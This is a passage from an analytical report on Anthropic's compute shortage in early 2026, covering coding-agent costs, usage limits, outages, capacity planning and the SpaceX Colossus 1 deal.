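*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that developers can also substantially reduce the tokens some tasks need by giving careful instructions. One reason is that an agent told only that "the tests are failing" has to search for the right files, and every file it opens stays in the context.

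### What developers and companies spend

Spending by real customers also suggests that coding uses far more computing than chat. In the third quarter of 2026, businesses on the Enterprise plan spent an average of less than $75 a month on each user who didn't use Claude Code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, 华尔街见闻 reports from the same filing. That would be up to about $1,500 a month each, though a typical programmer spends much less.

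Spending per developer has also risen. An older version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, from the time of its Sonnet 4 model, gave an average cost of $6 per developer per day and about $50–60 a month. The current version gives $13 per active day and $150–250 a month for companies. Dividing the monthly figures by the daily ones suggests that developers went from using Claude Code about 8–10 days a month to about 12–19.

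Heavier use explains only part of the increase in daily cost. Some developers have presumably switched to more expensive models, and the two averages may cover different groups of customers. Newer Claude models also split the same text into about 30% more tokens, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### Why flat subscriptions fit agents badly

A fixed-price subscription works if most customers use less than they pay for and make up for the few who use more. Bai and colleagues argue that this suits chatbots, because a typical person sends a fairly predictable number of messages. People can only read and type so fast. An agent keeps calling the model without waiting for a person, and a developer can start a second agent while the first is still running.

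The sessions in *TraceLab* show how uneven agent use is. At API prices, the median session cost $0.61 and the mean was $9.70. The most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each, almost as much as a month of the $200 Max plan. A company that set its price by the median user would lose a lot of money on the heaviest users.

A very heavy user might run three agents without a break for eight hours a day. At the average times Zhu and colleagues measured, each 50-call session in the worked example would take about 24 minutes, including tool use, so the three agents would complete 60 sessions a day. At $2.72 each, those sessions would cost $163 a day, or about $3,300 over 20 working days.

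Anthropic's own costs are lower than its API prices. According to figures in its S-1, it spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the heavy user would cost about $480 a month to serve, more than twice the price of the $200 plan. The ratio is an average over very different customers, so the real cost could be well above or below this. Usage limits exist partly to prevent such losses, and most subscribers use far less than this user.

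A fixed price also gives subscribers little reason to save tokens within their usage limits, and it attracts the people who would pay the most under usage-based pricing. According to the developer Schmalbach, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent programs such as OpenClaw in April 2026 because of the strain on its computing and engineering resources.

Other parts of the industry were moving towards charging by use. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, switched to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026, according to the software company Qt. Anthropic planned to bill subscribers separately for automated use at API prices, but put the change on hold. It had already moved its large business customers from deep discounts to API prices. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* attributes that move mainly to the success of coding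 agents. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have cut back on Claude Code because of its cost.

Timing makes the problem worse, because a data center can't save unused overnight capacity for the next morning. If 60% of a day's use falls within eight working hours, the load in those hours is 1.8 times the daily average, and the company needs enough chips for that peak. Most sessions still depend on a person, although scheduled ones do run overnight. Waiting for the developer took up 92% of the total session time that Zhu and colleagues recorded, so much of the load follows office hours. A monthly fee also gives subscribers no reason to move their work to quieter hours.

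### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has not said how much of its compute Claude Code uses. Claude Code's share of revenue is a poor guide to this, because subscribers who use their full allowance need far more computing per dollar they pay than businesses paying API prices. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how many subscribers it has, so outsiders can't estimate their total use from typical sessions.

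Serving customers made up less than a fifth of Anthropic's combined spending on serving and research computing in the first half of 2026. If that share includes all paid use of Claude Code, customers' use of the tool also accounted for less than a fifth of the spending. Use by Anthropic's own engineers would be additional.

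## How did the shortage show in the service before May?

In March and April 2026, Anthropic reduced how much subscribers could use its service at busy hours, stopped covering outside agent tools under their plans, and had frequent outages. It blamed demand or capacity for both restrictions and, in part, for the outages. Many other complaints from those weeks had different causes.

| Date | Episode | Did Anthropic blame capacity? | Is a shortage the best explanation? |
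|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March–20 April | Three product changes made Claude Code worse, and one also used up limits too fast | No | No |
| 13–28 March | Five-hour limits doubled outside peak hours | No | Probably |
| 26 March–6 May | Five-hour limits ran out faster at peak hours | Yes | Yes |
| From 4 April | Subscriptions stopped covering outside agent tools | Yes | Partly, along with cost |
| November 2025 onwards | Business customers moved to pay-by-use | No | No |
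| About 21 April | Some new Pro subscribers did not get Claude Code | Not directly | Unclear |
| January–April | Outages | Partly | Partly |

### Moving work out of peak hours

From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of free, Pro, Max and Team users except between 5 and 11 am Pacific time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The extra use did not count towards weekly limits. The excluded hours were 8 am to 2 pm in New York and noon to 6 pm in London, when Americans and Europeans are both at work.

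The terms give no reason for the offer, but its hours suggest that Anthropic had chips to spare only when those offices were closed. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) had been more generous, doubling Pro and Max limits for the whole last week of December, when many offices are closed.

On 26 March, Anthropic also reduced how much people could use Claude at peak hours. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that free, Pro and Max users would go through their five-hour limits faster from 5 to 11 am Pacific on weekdays. He did not say how much faster. He wrote that the change was "to manage growing demand for Claude", as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). Anthropic never listed these hours on a support page, according to TokenKarma's *Peak Hours and Usage Limits*, and it lifted the reduction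 for Claude Code on 6 May.

About 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before, Shihipar estimated. The effect varied by plan:

- Pro subscribers were the most affected, but Anthropic gave no figure for them.
- On the $200 Max plan, only around 2% would notice a difference, according to PiunikaWeb.
- Anthropic gave no separate figures for free users or the $100 Max plan.

The 7% is a share of people, and those who reach their limits use more than others on the same plan, so they probably accounted for well over 7% of subscribers' use during those hours.

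Weekly limits did not change. Users would get more done in sessions outside peak hours, according to The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours*, and Shihipar advised them to move large background jobs to those times. The Letter Two compared this to a power company asking households to use less electricity at busy times.

Moving work in this way lets the same chips serve more people. Suppose a company's chips can handle 100 jobs an hour. Customers want 130 jobs an hour during six peak hours and 60 an hour during the other 18. The company then persuades them to move 30 jobs from each peak hour to quieter times:

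| Jobs per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Served in the 6 peak hours | 600 | 600 |
| Served in the other 18 hours | 1,080 | 1,260 |
| Turned away | 180 | 0 |
| Total served | 1,680 | 1,860 |

The company serves 11% more jobs without buying more chips. In practice, though, the chips aren't necessarily idle in quiet hours. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so customers who move to the evening may take capacity from research.

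Fast growth also quickly uses up the gain. The chips in the example can handle at most 2,400 jobs a day. If demand tripled every three months, as Anthropic's revenue roughly did in early 2026, it would pass that limit in about three weeks, even if customers spread their work evenly.

A shortage best explains the 26 March change. Anthropic left its weekly limits alone and reduced use only when its systems were busiest. If it had mainly wanted to spend less on its subscribers, it would have cut the weekly limits.

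OpenAI took advantage of the change. It reset Codex usage limits on all plans the same day, PiunikaWeb reported. It also said it would double limits, according to Axios. These offers were partly marketing, but a company as short of chips as Anthropic would have struggled to make them.

### Limits that ran out too fast

Subscribers complained before the 26 March announcement. PiunikaWeb's *Claude Max subscribers left frustrated after usage limits drained rapidly* (2026) reported on 24 March that usage meters were rising abnormally quickly, in some cases from 52% to 91% within minutes. In an update two days later, one user said that three prompts to an Opus model had used up a session that previously lasted for fifteen.

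Anthropic later found a fault in Claude Code that had this effect. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, says the company introduced the fault on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

The fault came from an attempt to reduce computation. When a session has been idle for over an hour, its cache has usually expired, so the next message makes the model process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted Claude Code to remove the model's old reasoning once at that point to leave less text to process, but Claude Code kept removing it at every later turn.

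As a result, Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also changed the conversation partway through, so the cache no longer matched and the model had to reprocess everything after that point.

Anthropic believes the fault explains the reports of limits draining too fast, and it did not blame capacity. The fault could explain those reports without a shortage, but it must have made the shortage slightly worse because the repeated work ran on Anthropic's chips.

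The fault can't explain the complaints of 23 and 24 March, because Anthropic had not introduced it yet. Shihipar suggested that some extreme cases came from ordinary cache misses, especially when people resumed long conversations. Anthropic may also have begun testing the tighter peak-hour limits before announcing them, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### The decline in Claude Code's quality

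The same April account describes two other changes that made Claude Code worse. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, then removed it on 20 April after one test showed a 3% drop in performance. None of the three changes affected API customers. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on the day it published the account.

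Fortune (2026) wrote that this account would probably increase speculation that Anthropic was short of compute. Anthropic denied ever degrading its models on purpose. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic wrote after similar complaints in 2025, went further and said the company never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The effort setting is the most suspicious of the three changes, because a model that thinks less uses less computing. Anthropic said that high effort sometimes made Claude Code think for so long that it appeared frozen, and that it used up people's usage limits. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, denied that the company had made the change secretly. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, he pointed out that Claude Code had shown users a notice with the option to switch back.

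The timing supports Anthropic's account. The company restored high effort as the default on 7 April, three days after restricting outside tools for lack of capacity, and gave its next model, Opus 4.7, an even higher default. A company that was making its product worse to save chips would be unlikely to do this. The shortage may still have contributed indirectly, since people with tight limits have more reason to want a model that uses fewer tokens.

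Anthropic's account doesn't cover every complaint. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, wrote that Claude Code had become worse between January and February, before any of the three changes. The shortage doesn't clearly explain the decline she reported either.

### Outside agent tools

At noon Pacific time on 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' normal allowance with other companies' agent tools. The rule applied first to OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that can run agents around the clock. Subscribers could still use such tools if they paid for the extra use, and Anthropic offered a one-time credit and discounts of up to 30% to ease the change.

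Anthropic blamed capacity for its limits on using third-party tools with Claude subscriptions. In an email that a reader posted in the discussion *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, it wrote that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to prioritize customers using its own products. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Cherny said much the same in public and added that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

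Cost was probably just as important. An OpenClaw agent running for a full day can use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, according to The Next Web (2026). That seems high, since the three busy coding agents in the previous section's example would use about $490 in 24 hours. Subscribers' existing limits would also have kept them far below $5,000 a day. But a plan could still be worth far more than its price. Willison, a moderately heavy user of Claude Code itself, got about $1,200 of tokens in 30 days from a $100 plan.

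An agent that runs around the clock matters mainly because it can reach its owner's usage limits day after day, while most people stay well below theirs. That strains both computing capacity and profit margins.

The new rule was also poorly targeted if its only purpose was to relieve a shortage, because it applied at all hours, not just at peak times. Anthropic kept a version of it after the SpaceX deal. In mid-May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that subscribers would be able to use outside tools again, but only with a separate monthly credit.

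### Business customers and pay-by-use

In mid-April, reports appeared that Anthropic was changing how it charged large businesses. Enterprise customers had paid a flat fee of up to $200 a month per user, which included some discounted use. Under the new system, they paid $20 per user plus the API price for every token. According to Gizmodo, a consultant who helps companies negotiate software contracts said this could triple the cost for some customers.

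The Information first reported the switch to usage-based billing on 14 April and described it as part of Anthropic's response to surging demand, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*. But Anthropic told Gizmodo that it had introduced the system in November 2025, and Gizmodo found it described on an archived support page from January. Existing contracts switch at renewal, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, so many customers noticed only in April.

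Anthropic said that sharing one pool of usage across a company meant that "heavy users don't hit walls", and did not mention capacity. A shortage is a poor explanation for the system, which predates the surge of early 2026 and began when Anthropic's growth was slowing. Willison points out that OpenAI also switched Codex to token-based pricing in April. OpenAI was loosening its usage limits that spring. Both companies probably wanted prices to reflect what agents cost to run. The higher prices may have freed some capacity by discouraging wasteful use.

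### The Pro plan test

Around 21 April, Anthropic removed Claude Code from the features listed for the $20 Pro plan on its website, without announcing the change. The cheapest plan that still included it was Max, at $100. Anthropic also changed the title of a support page from "Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max plan" to one that mentioned only Max, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*.

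Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, then explained on X that the company was running a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups. Existing subscribers would keep Claude Code. Anthropic restored the old pricing page within hours, and Avasare called the public change a mistake. The test seems to have continued, according to *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026).

A test this small would have saved almost no computing, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic was considering than of rationing. Willison thought the company was looking for ways to increase revenue. The Decoder took Avasare's comments to mean that people's use of Claude had outgrown the Pro and Max plans, which could refer to capacity, cost or both. Removing an expensive tool from the cheapest plan would help with either.

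OpenAI again used the episode to advertise. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, promised to keep it in OpenAI's free and $20 plans and wrote, "We have the compute and efficient models to support it."

### Outages and uptime

Anthropic admitted the problem most clearly on 20 April, when it announced more computing from Amazon. It wrote that its growth put "an inevitable strain" on its infrastructure, and that growth in consumer use in particular had made the service slower and less reliable for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours.

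Anthropic (2026) publishes on its status page how much of the previous 90 days each service was available. The table shows the figures from 31 March and 10 June and converts the March figures into hours. The June figures cover all of April, but also the first five weeks after the SpaceX deal.

| Service | 90 days to 31 March | Equivalent downtime | Anthropic, 90 days to 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|
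| claude.ai, the chat website | 98.89% | 24 hours | 98.82% |
| API | 99.04% | 21 hours | 99.17% |
| Claude Code | 99.27% | 16 hours | 99.02% |
| Claude for Government | 99.88% | under 3 hours | 99.92% |

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives a similar figure for the API over the 90 days to late April and calls that figure substandard for business software.

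Anthropic's status page lists an incident on 12 of the 15 days from 17 to 31 March. In April, Anthropic reported 49 incidents, and for 6% of the month at least one was open, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026). These counts include minor problems that affected few people.

It's hard to tell how many outages a lack of chips caused. Several incidents in the March log were login failures, and another came from a faulty release of the desktop app. On 2 March, as Claude reached the top of Apple's US free-app chart, the chat website went down but the API kept working, according to Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026). A general shortage of chips would probably have affected both, unless Anthropic was giving the API priority.

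A network problem at a cloud provider caused the long disruption to the Opus and Sonnet models on 26 and 27 March. Alex, an Anthropic reliability engineer, explained this in a Hacker News discussion, timpera's *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026*. When another user asked whether Anthropic often ran out of capacity, Alex replied that the general trend behind the outages was "unprecedented growth", which left too little time to redesign systems before the extra traffic arrived. More chips alone would not have solved that problem, because the growth that caused the shortage was also breaking the software and networks around the chips.

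Claude was less reliable than its main rivals by one measure. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which people in the US reported more than ten times the median daily number of problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. The four services had 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, and Claude had 39 of them, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

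That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Ookla's data begin in January 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, and Claude had far fewer users then. If the median covers the whole period, a fast-growing service passes the threshold more easily. For example, if Claude now had three times as many users as in the period that set the median, it would need only about 3.3 times its current normal number of reports to count as having a very bad day.

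## Why had Anthropic not secured enough computing in advance?

Anthropic ordered less computing than it would need if it grew as fast as possible, because it feared bankruptcy if growth slowed. It had to commit to purchases a year or two ahead and pay for them whether or not customers came. Its caution was reasonable given its finances in 2025, although it could probably have afforded a few hundred more megawatts as a reserve. It also used only about a quarter of its computing for paying customers, and the rest for research and other purposes.

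### The danger of overbuying

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, three months before the SpaceX deal. He said that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so Anthropic already had to decide how much computing it would want in 2027. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

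Amodei then imagined buying $1 trillion of computing a year to match. If revenue were only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold a year or if the growth came a year late.

His example overstates the danger because the company in it spends all its expected revenue on computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned a little over $2 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, it would need only about $500 billion of computing for $1 trillion of revenue. The table shows what would be left after paying for computing in each case.

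| What happens by the end of 2027 | Annual revenue | Left after a $1 trillion compute bill | Left after a $500 billion compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | $0 | $500 billion |
| Revenue falls slightly short | $800 billion | –$200 billion | $300 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | –$750 billion | –$250 billion |
| Tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | –$900 billion | –$400 billion |

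With the smaller bill, Anthropic could survive a slight shortfall, but growing only fivefold would still ruin it, even though that would be extraordinary growth for almost any other company.

Patel objected that Amodei also expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a year or two, and that anyone who believed this should buy as much computing as possible. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within a year, or take two years or even five.

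Anthropic therefore accepted some risk of having too little computing and some risk of having too much. In February, Amodei said it had bought enough computing for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for "the full 10x a year". In May he said the company had planned for growth of up to 10x. Both statements can be true if tenfold growth was its highest forecast and it ordered less computing than that would require. The February remark was mainly about capacity for 2027, but if Anthropic had ordered for 2026 in the same way, it would have run short even at tenfold growth.

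### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that it must pay for much of its computing however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. In a passage quoted by Kahn, the company wrote that to meet its commitments it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly". It also expects its growth rate to decline.

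*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of compute that Anthropic largely could not cancel. The quotation in the title suggests a minimum-spend contract, in which a customer pays the full amount it promised even if it uses less.

According to Sacra, Anthropic's amended November filing showed that it owed $69.8 billion under its purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months from 30 September. Its customers had contracted to buy $13.8 billion of services that it had not yet delivered. Even if Anthropic earned all of that in the same 12 months, it would cover only about a fifth of what the company owed. The rest would have to come from customers who were free to leave, or from cash.

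These sums are far larger than they were in early 2026 because Anthropic has signed many contracts since. But the company faced the same risk then, when it was smaller and had less cash.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by seeking long-term commitments from customers. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers large businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel.

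### How much should a cautious company buy?

The standard formula for the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing the demand, shows why a sensible buyer may often run short. It is used here only to illustrate Anthropic's situation, and there is no evidence that the company used it.

The formula needs two numbers:

- Cu is the cost of being one unit short, which is the profit the company would have made on that unit.
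- Co is the cost of having one unit too many, which is what the company paid for it.

Suppose the company is considering one more unit of computing. If demand turns out to be high enough, the unit earns Cu. If not, it loses Co. Buying more is worthwhile as long as the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The company should therefore stop at the level of demand where

probability that demand does not exceed this level = Cu / (Cu + Co)

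If each $1 unit of compute brings in $2 of revenue, the company loses $1 of profit for every unit it lacks and $1 of spending for every unit it doesn't use. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%, so the company should buy enough to meet its median demand forecast, and it will run short half the time. If each unused dollar commits it to three years of payments, the cost of an unused unit rises to $3. The result then falls to 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%, and the company will run short three times out of four.

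For example, a company might think that demand is equally likely to grow 2-fold, 5-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold next year. If it aims for a 50% chance of meeting demand, it should buy enough computing for 5-fold growth. If it aims for a 25% chance, it should buy enough only for 2-fold growth, even though it expects to need more.

However, the result depends heavily on how much revenue an extra dollar of compute brings in. The $2 is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, including research, which brings in no immediate revenue. Extra compute used only for paying customers can bring in more. The table compares four possible ratios, two of which divide Anthropic's revenue by its cost of serving customers, based on Kahn's figures.

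| Revenue per $1 of compute | Where the ratio comes from | Result if an unused dollar costs $1 | Result if it costs $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.14 | Serving customers, first half of 2025 | 12% | 4% |
| $2.00 | All Anthropic's compute, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 25% |
| $3.00 | Serving customers in Amodei's simplified model of the industry | 67% | 40% |
| $6.80 | Serving customers, first half of 2026 | 85% | 66% |

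In early 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic almost as much as they paid, so it had little to gain from spare capacity. A year later, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.80, and at that ratio the formula favours buying enough capacity to meet all but the highest demand forecasts. The $6.80 is probably somewhat too high, because it leaves out selling costs and possibly the share of sales that cloud companies keep. Anthropic had to order its capacity for early 2026 when the ratio was still closer to its early 2025 level, and by the time that capacity arrived, running short had become far more expensive.

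The formula's assumption of three years of wasted payments is pessimistic for a growing company. One that bought twice as much computing as it needed and then grew fivefold a year would use it all in about five months. But the formula also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which is a good reason to buy less. It leaves out the option of renting extra capacity late, too, which gives a company less reason to buy early. However, Anthropic says in its amended S-1, which Rijo quotes, that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

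Anthropic has since committed to far more computing. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the November filing. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the high price of short-term compute may help explain this.

### OpenAI's criticism

OpenAI argued in April 2026 that Anthropic had misjudged demand. In a memo to investors, it described Anthropic as short of compute and its own larger capacity as a lasting advantage, according to Quartz (2026). Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame".

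In a memo to staff, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, said Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute", according to the newsletter Universe of AI. She said this had led to throttling and weaker availability for Anthropic's customers, according to another newsletter, The Slop.

In the February interview, Amodei suggested that some competitors didn't understand the risks they were taking and had "not written down the spreadsheet". Kim largely agreed with OpenAI, arguing that its chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly looked right to have bet on more computing, and that Anthropic's caution would probably hurt it.

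Anthropic doesn't publish its total capacity. The table shows OpenAI's figures for both companies, as The Edge Singapore and Quartz report them.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2027 | low double digits of GW | 7–8 GW |
| 2030 | about 30 GW | – |

Anthropic's spending suggests that OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW is about right. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10–15 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026. That is an annual rate of $17.9 billion, enough for an average of 1.2–1.8 GW.

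Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, if OpenAI's figures are right, and about 83% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, before deducting the cloud companies' share. It therefore ran short because demand grew so quickly in 2026, rather than because it started the year with unusually little computing for a business of its size.

The forecasts are much weaker evidence. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and had a strong incentive to present Anthropic as falling behind. Its memo also came before Anthropic announced its agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW. When Patel suggested in February that Anthropic might have 10 GW by 2027 or 2028, Amodei said such numbers were too small. OpenAI's 30 GW is only a plan, and Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reporting that roughly half of the data centers due to open in the US faced delays or cancellation.

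OpenAI did have a real advantage that spring, however. It was loosening its usage limits while Anthropic was tightening its own.

### What Anthropic could have known in 2025

Anthropic's finances in 2025 gave it reason to be cautious about buying compute. In the first nine months of the year, it spent $4.4 billion on compute and earned $2.5 billion in revenue, according to Sacra. Quarterly growth was slowing. That summer, the company reportedly told investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028, according to Augment.

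Anthropic also had much less money than it does now. Its September 2025 funding round raised $13 billion, about the cost of one gigawatt for a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic has spent very little of what it has raised and had $131 billion on hand. But $95 billion of its funding came from two rounds in February and May 2026, too late to order new data centers for that spring.

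There is also a good case that Anthropic should have expected to need more computing. After two years of roughly tenfold growth, it could reasonably have forecast a third. But one of its earlier internal projections, which Patience cites, put its cloud costs at about $80 billion through 2029. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would spend $80 billion in about two years. The projection evidently assumed much slower growth than the company had been seeing.

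A useful reserve would also have been fairly affordable. Paying customers used only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing, so the company could have served twice as many without doubling the total. At Amodei's prices, 300 megawatts would have cost $3–4.5 billion a year. That was a lot for a company that had just raised $13 billion, but it would not have meant risking the company's survival on tenfold growth.

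It is less certain that Anthropic could have found that much extra capacity. According to Forlini, its S-1 calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first. But 300 megawatts is only 2–3% of the 10–15 GW that Amodei expected the industry to build in 2026.

Anthropic's $417 billion total for compute deals most likely covers deals it signed after 31 December 2025, since it announced its largest contracts in 2026. Forlini's article dates the deals to 31 December 2025, which might suggest that Anthropic had bought plenty of computing in advance, but Forlini probably misread an accounting date in the filing.

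Anthropic had no good reason to expect the growth it saw in early 2026, so it was right not to buy enough computing for it. But having so little in reserve was probably a mistake. The mistake was partly one of timing. Run-rate revenue at the end of October was about nine times that of the previous December, which was within the range Anthropic had planned for, but most of the growth came months earlier than it would have at a steady tenfold pace.

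### Could research have given way to customers?

Anthropic could also have served more customers by doing less research, but it is hard to tell how much computing it could have moved because the published figures conflict. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, add up to $12.1 billion, but the filing's total for compute and infrastructure is $8.9 billion.

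The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including salaries and stock awards. Its operating costs for the half-year were about $17.0 billion, so the two figures would leave a plausible $4.9 billion for sales, marketing and administration.

If the $2.4 billion is all compute, subtracting it from the total gives a better estimate of the split. Kahn also reports that this cost rose 135% from a year earlier.

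| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4 times |
| Everything else | about $1.3 billion | about $6.5 billion | 5 times |
| Share spent on serving customers | 44% | 27% | |

On these figures, 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving customers, rather than the 20% implied by Kahn's two numbers. "Everything else" is mostly research and training but also includes employees' use of Claude.

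It is unclear where Anthropic books the cost of serving free users. If the $2.4 billion includes that cost, Anthropic spent less than 27% on serving paying customers. If Anthropic counts it as a marketing expense, it falls under "everything else", and the company spent more than 27% on serving all users. The $2.4 billion may also include costs other than compute, such as payment processing.

Even with these uncertainties, Anthropic seems to have had plenty of research computing that it could have moved to customers. If the same shares apply to electrical power, everything other than serving customers used about 0.9–1.3 GW. Moving roughly a quarter to a third of that to customers would have provided as much capacity as Colossus 1 and increased the computing available to customers by more than half.

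Amodei's account of the industry implies that compute should have shifted from research to customers automatically. He told Patel that an AI company first decides how much compute to buy, and demand then determines how much is left for research. If demand is higher than expected, "research gets squeezed". Some of this shift may have happened in the spring. Anthropic earned about $1.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter and $2.08 in the second, which would fit such a shift. More efficient software or a more profitable mix of customers could also explain the increase.

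But Anthropic limited customers' usage in March and April instead of making up the whole shortage with computing meant for research. Almost 80% of the increase in its compute spending over the year to the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than serving customers. The shortage that customers experienced was therefore partly Anthropic's choice.

Anthropic can't easily switch the chips in a large training run to serving customers for six busy hours a day. Half-year averages also don't show how full its systems were at peak times. Still, the company has software that distributes work among several types of chip and cloud providers, according to Forlini, so it should be able to move at least some capacity.

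The business reason was probably more important. Amodei pointed out that an AI company that stops improving its models soon loses customers to competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. He also attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period of weaker model quality. If he is right, taking more computing from research in the spring could have reduced Anthropic's sales later in the year.

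However, Amodei said that raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's compute would bring only a modest improvement, because each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. By the same logic, cutting research from about 70% to 50% would do only modest harm. But he was describing a company that spends $50 billion a year on research computing, about four times as much as Anthropic did in early 2026, so a similar cut could have hurt Anthropic more.

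## Why could Colossus 1 deliver within a month when other contracts could not?

SpaceX had already built Colossus 1, connected it to power and filled it with chips, and it had moved its own training to a newer site. Anthropic's larger contracts mostly depended on data centers and chips that did not exist yet. The company would also have struggled to rent 300 megawatts elsewhere, because suppliers had already sold the GPU capacity due to open before August. Anthropic paid a high price for the speed, and SpaceX kept the right to end the deal at fairly short notice.

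### Anthropic's other contracts

The table compares delivery dates for Colossus 1 and the four other large contracts in Anthropic's May announcement:

| Supplier | Size | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to 5 GW | nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | from 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of Azure capacity | no date given |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of American data centers | no date given |
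| SpaceX (Colossus 1) | over 300 MW | within the month |

Anthropic announced the two largest contracts only in April 2026, while the Microsoft deal dates from November 2025, according to AllMind. Ji also mentions a recent deal that Anthropic left off its list, with CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs.

Contracts stated in dollars are hard to compare with those stated in gigawatts. At Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, the $30 billion Azure contract would pay for 400–600 megawatts for five years, but Anthropic did not say how long the contract runs. The Fluidstack money is for building data centers, so it adds no computing capacity until they open.

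Amazon was due to deliver first. In April, Anthropic said that more of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would come online in the first half of the year. If Amazon delivered its nearly 1 gigawatt at an even pace from 20 April to the end of December, Anthropic would get about 120 megawatts a month and would need about eleven weeks to receive as much as Colossus 1 offered at once. The real schedule isn't public, and data centers tend to open in large blocks, so Anthropic may have had to wait longer. But the SpaceX deal added to other new supply that was already on its way that spring.

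### Power, construction and chips

A new data center needs a large supply of electricity, a building with enough cooling, and chips. A delay in any one of them holds up the whole site.

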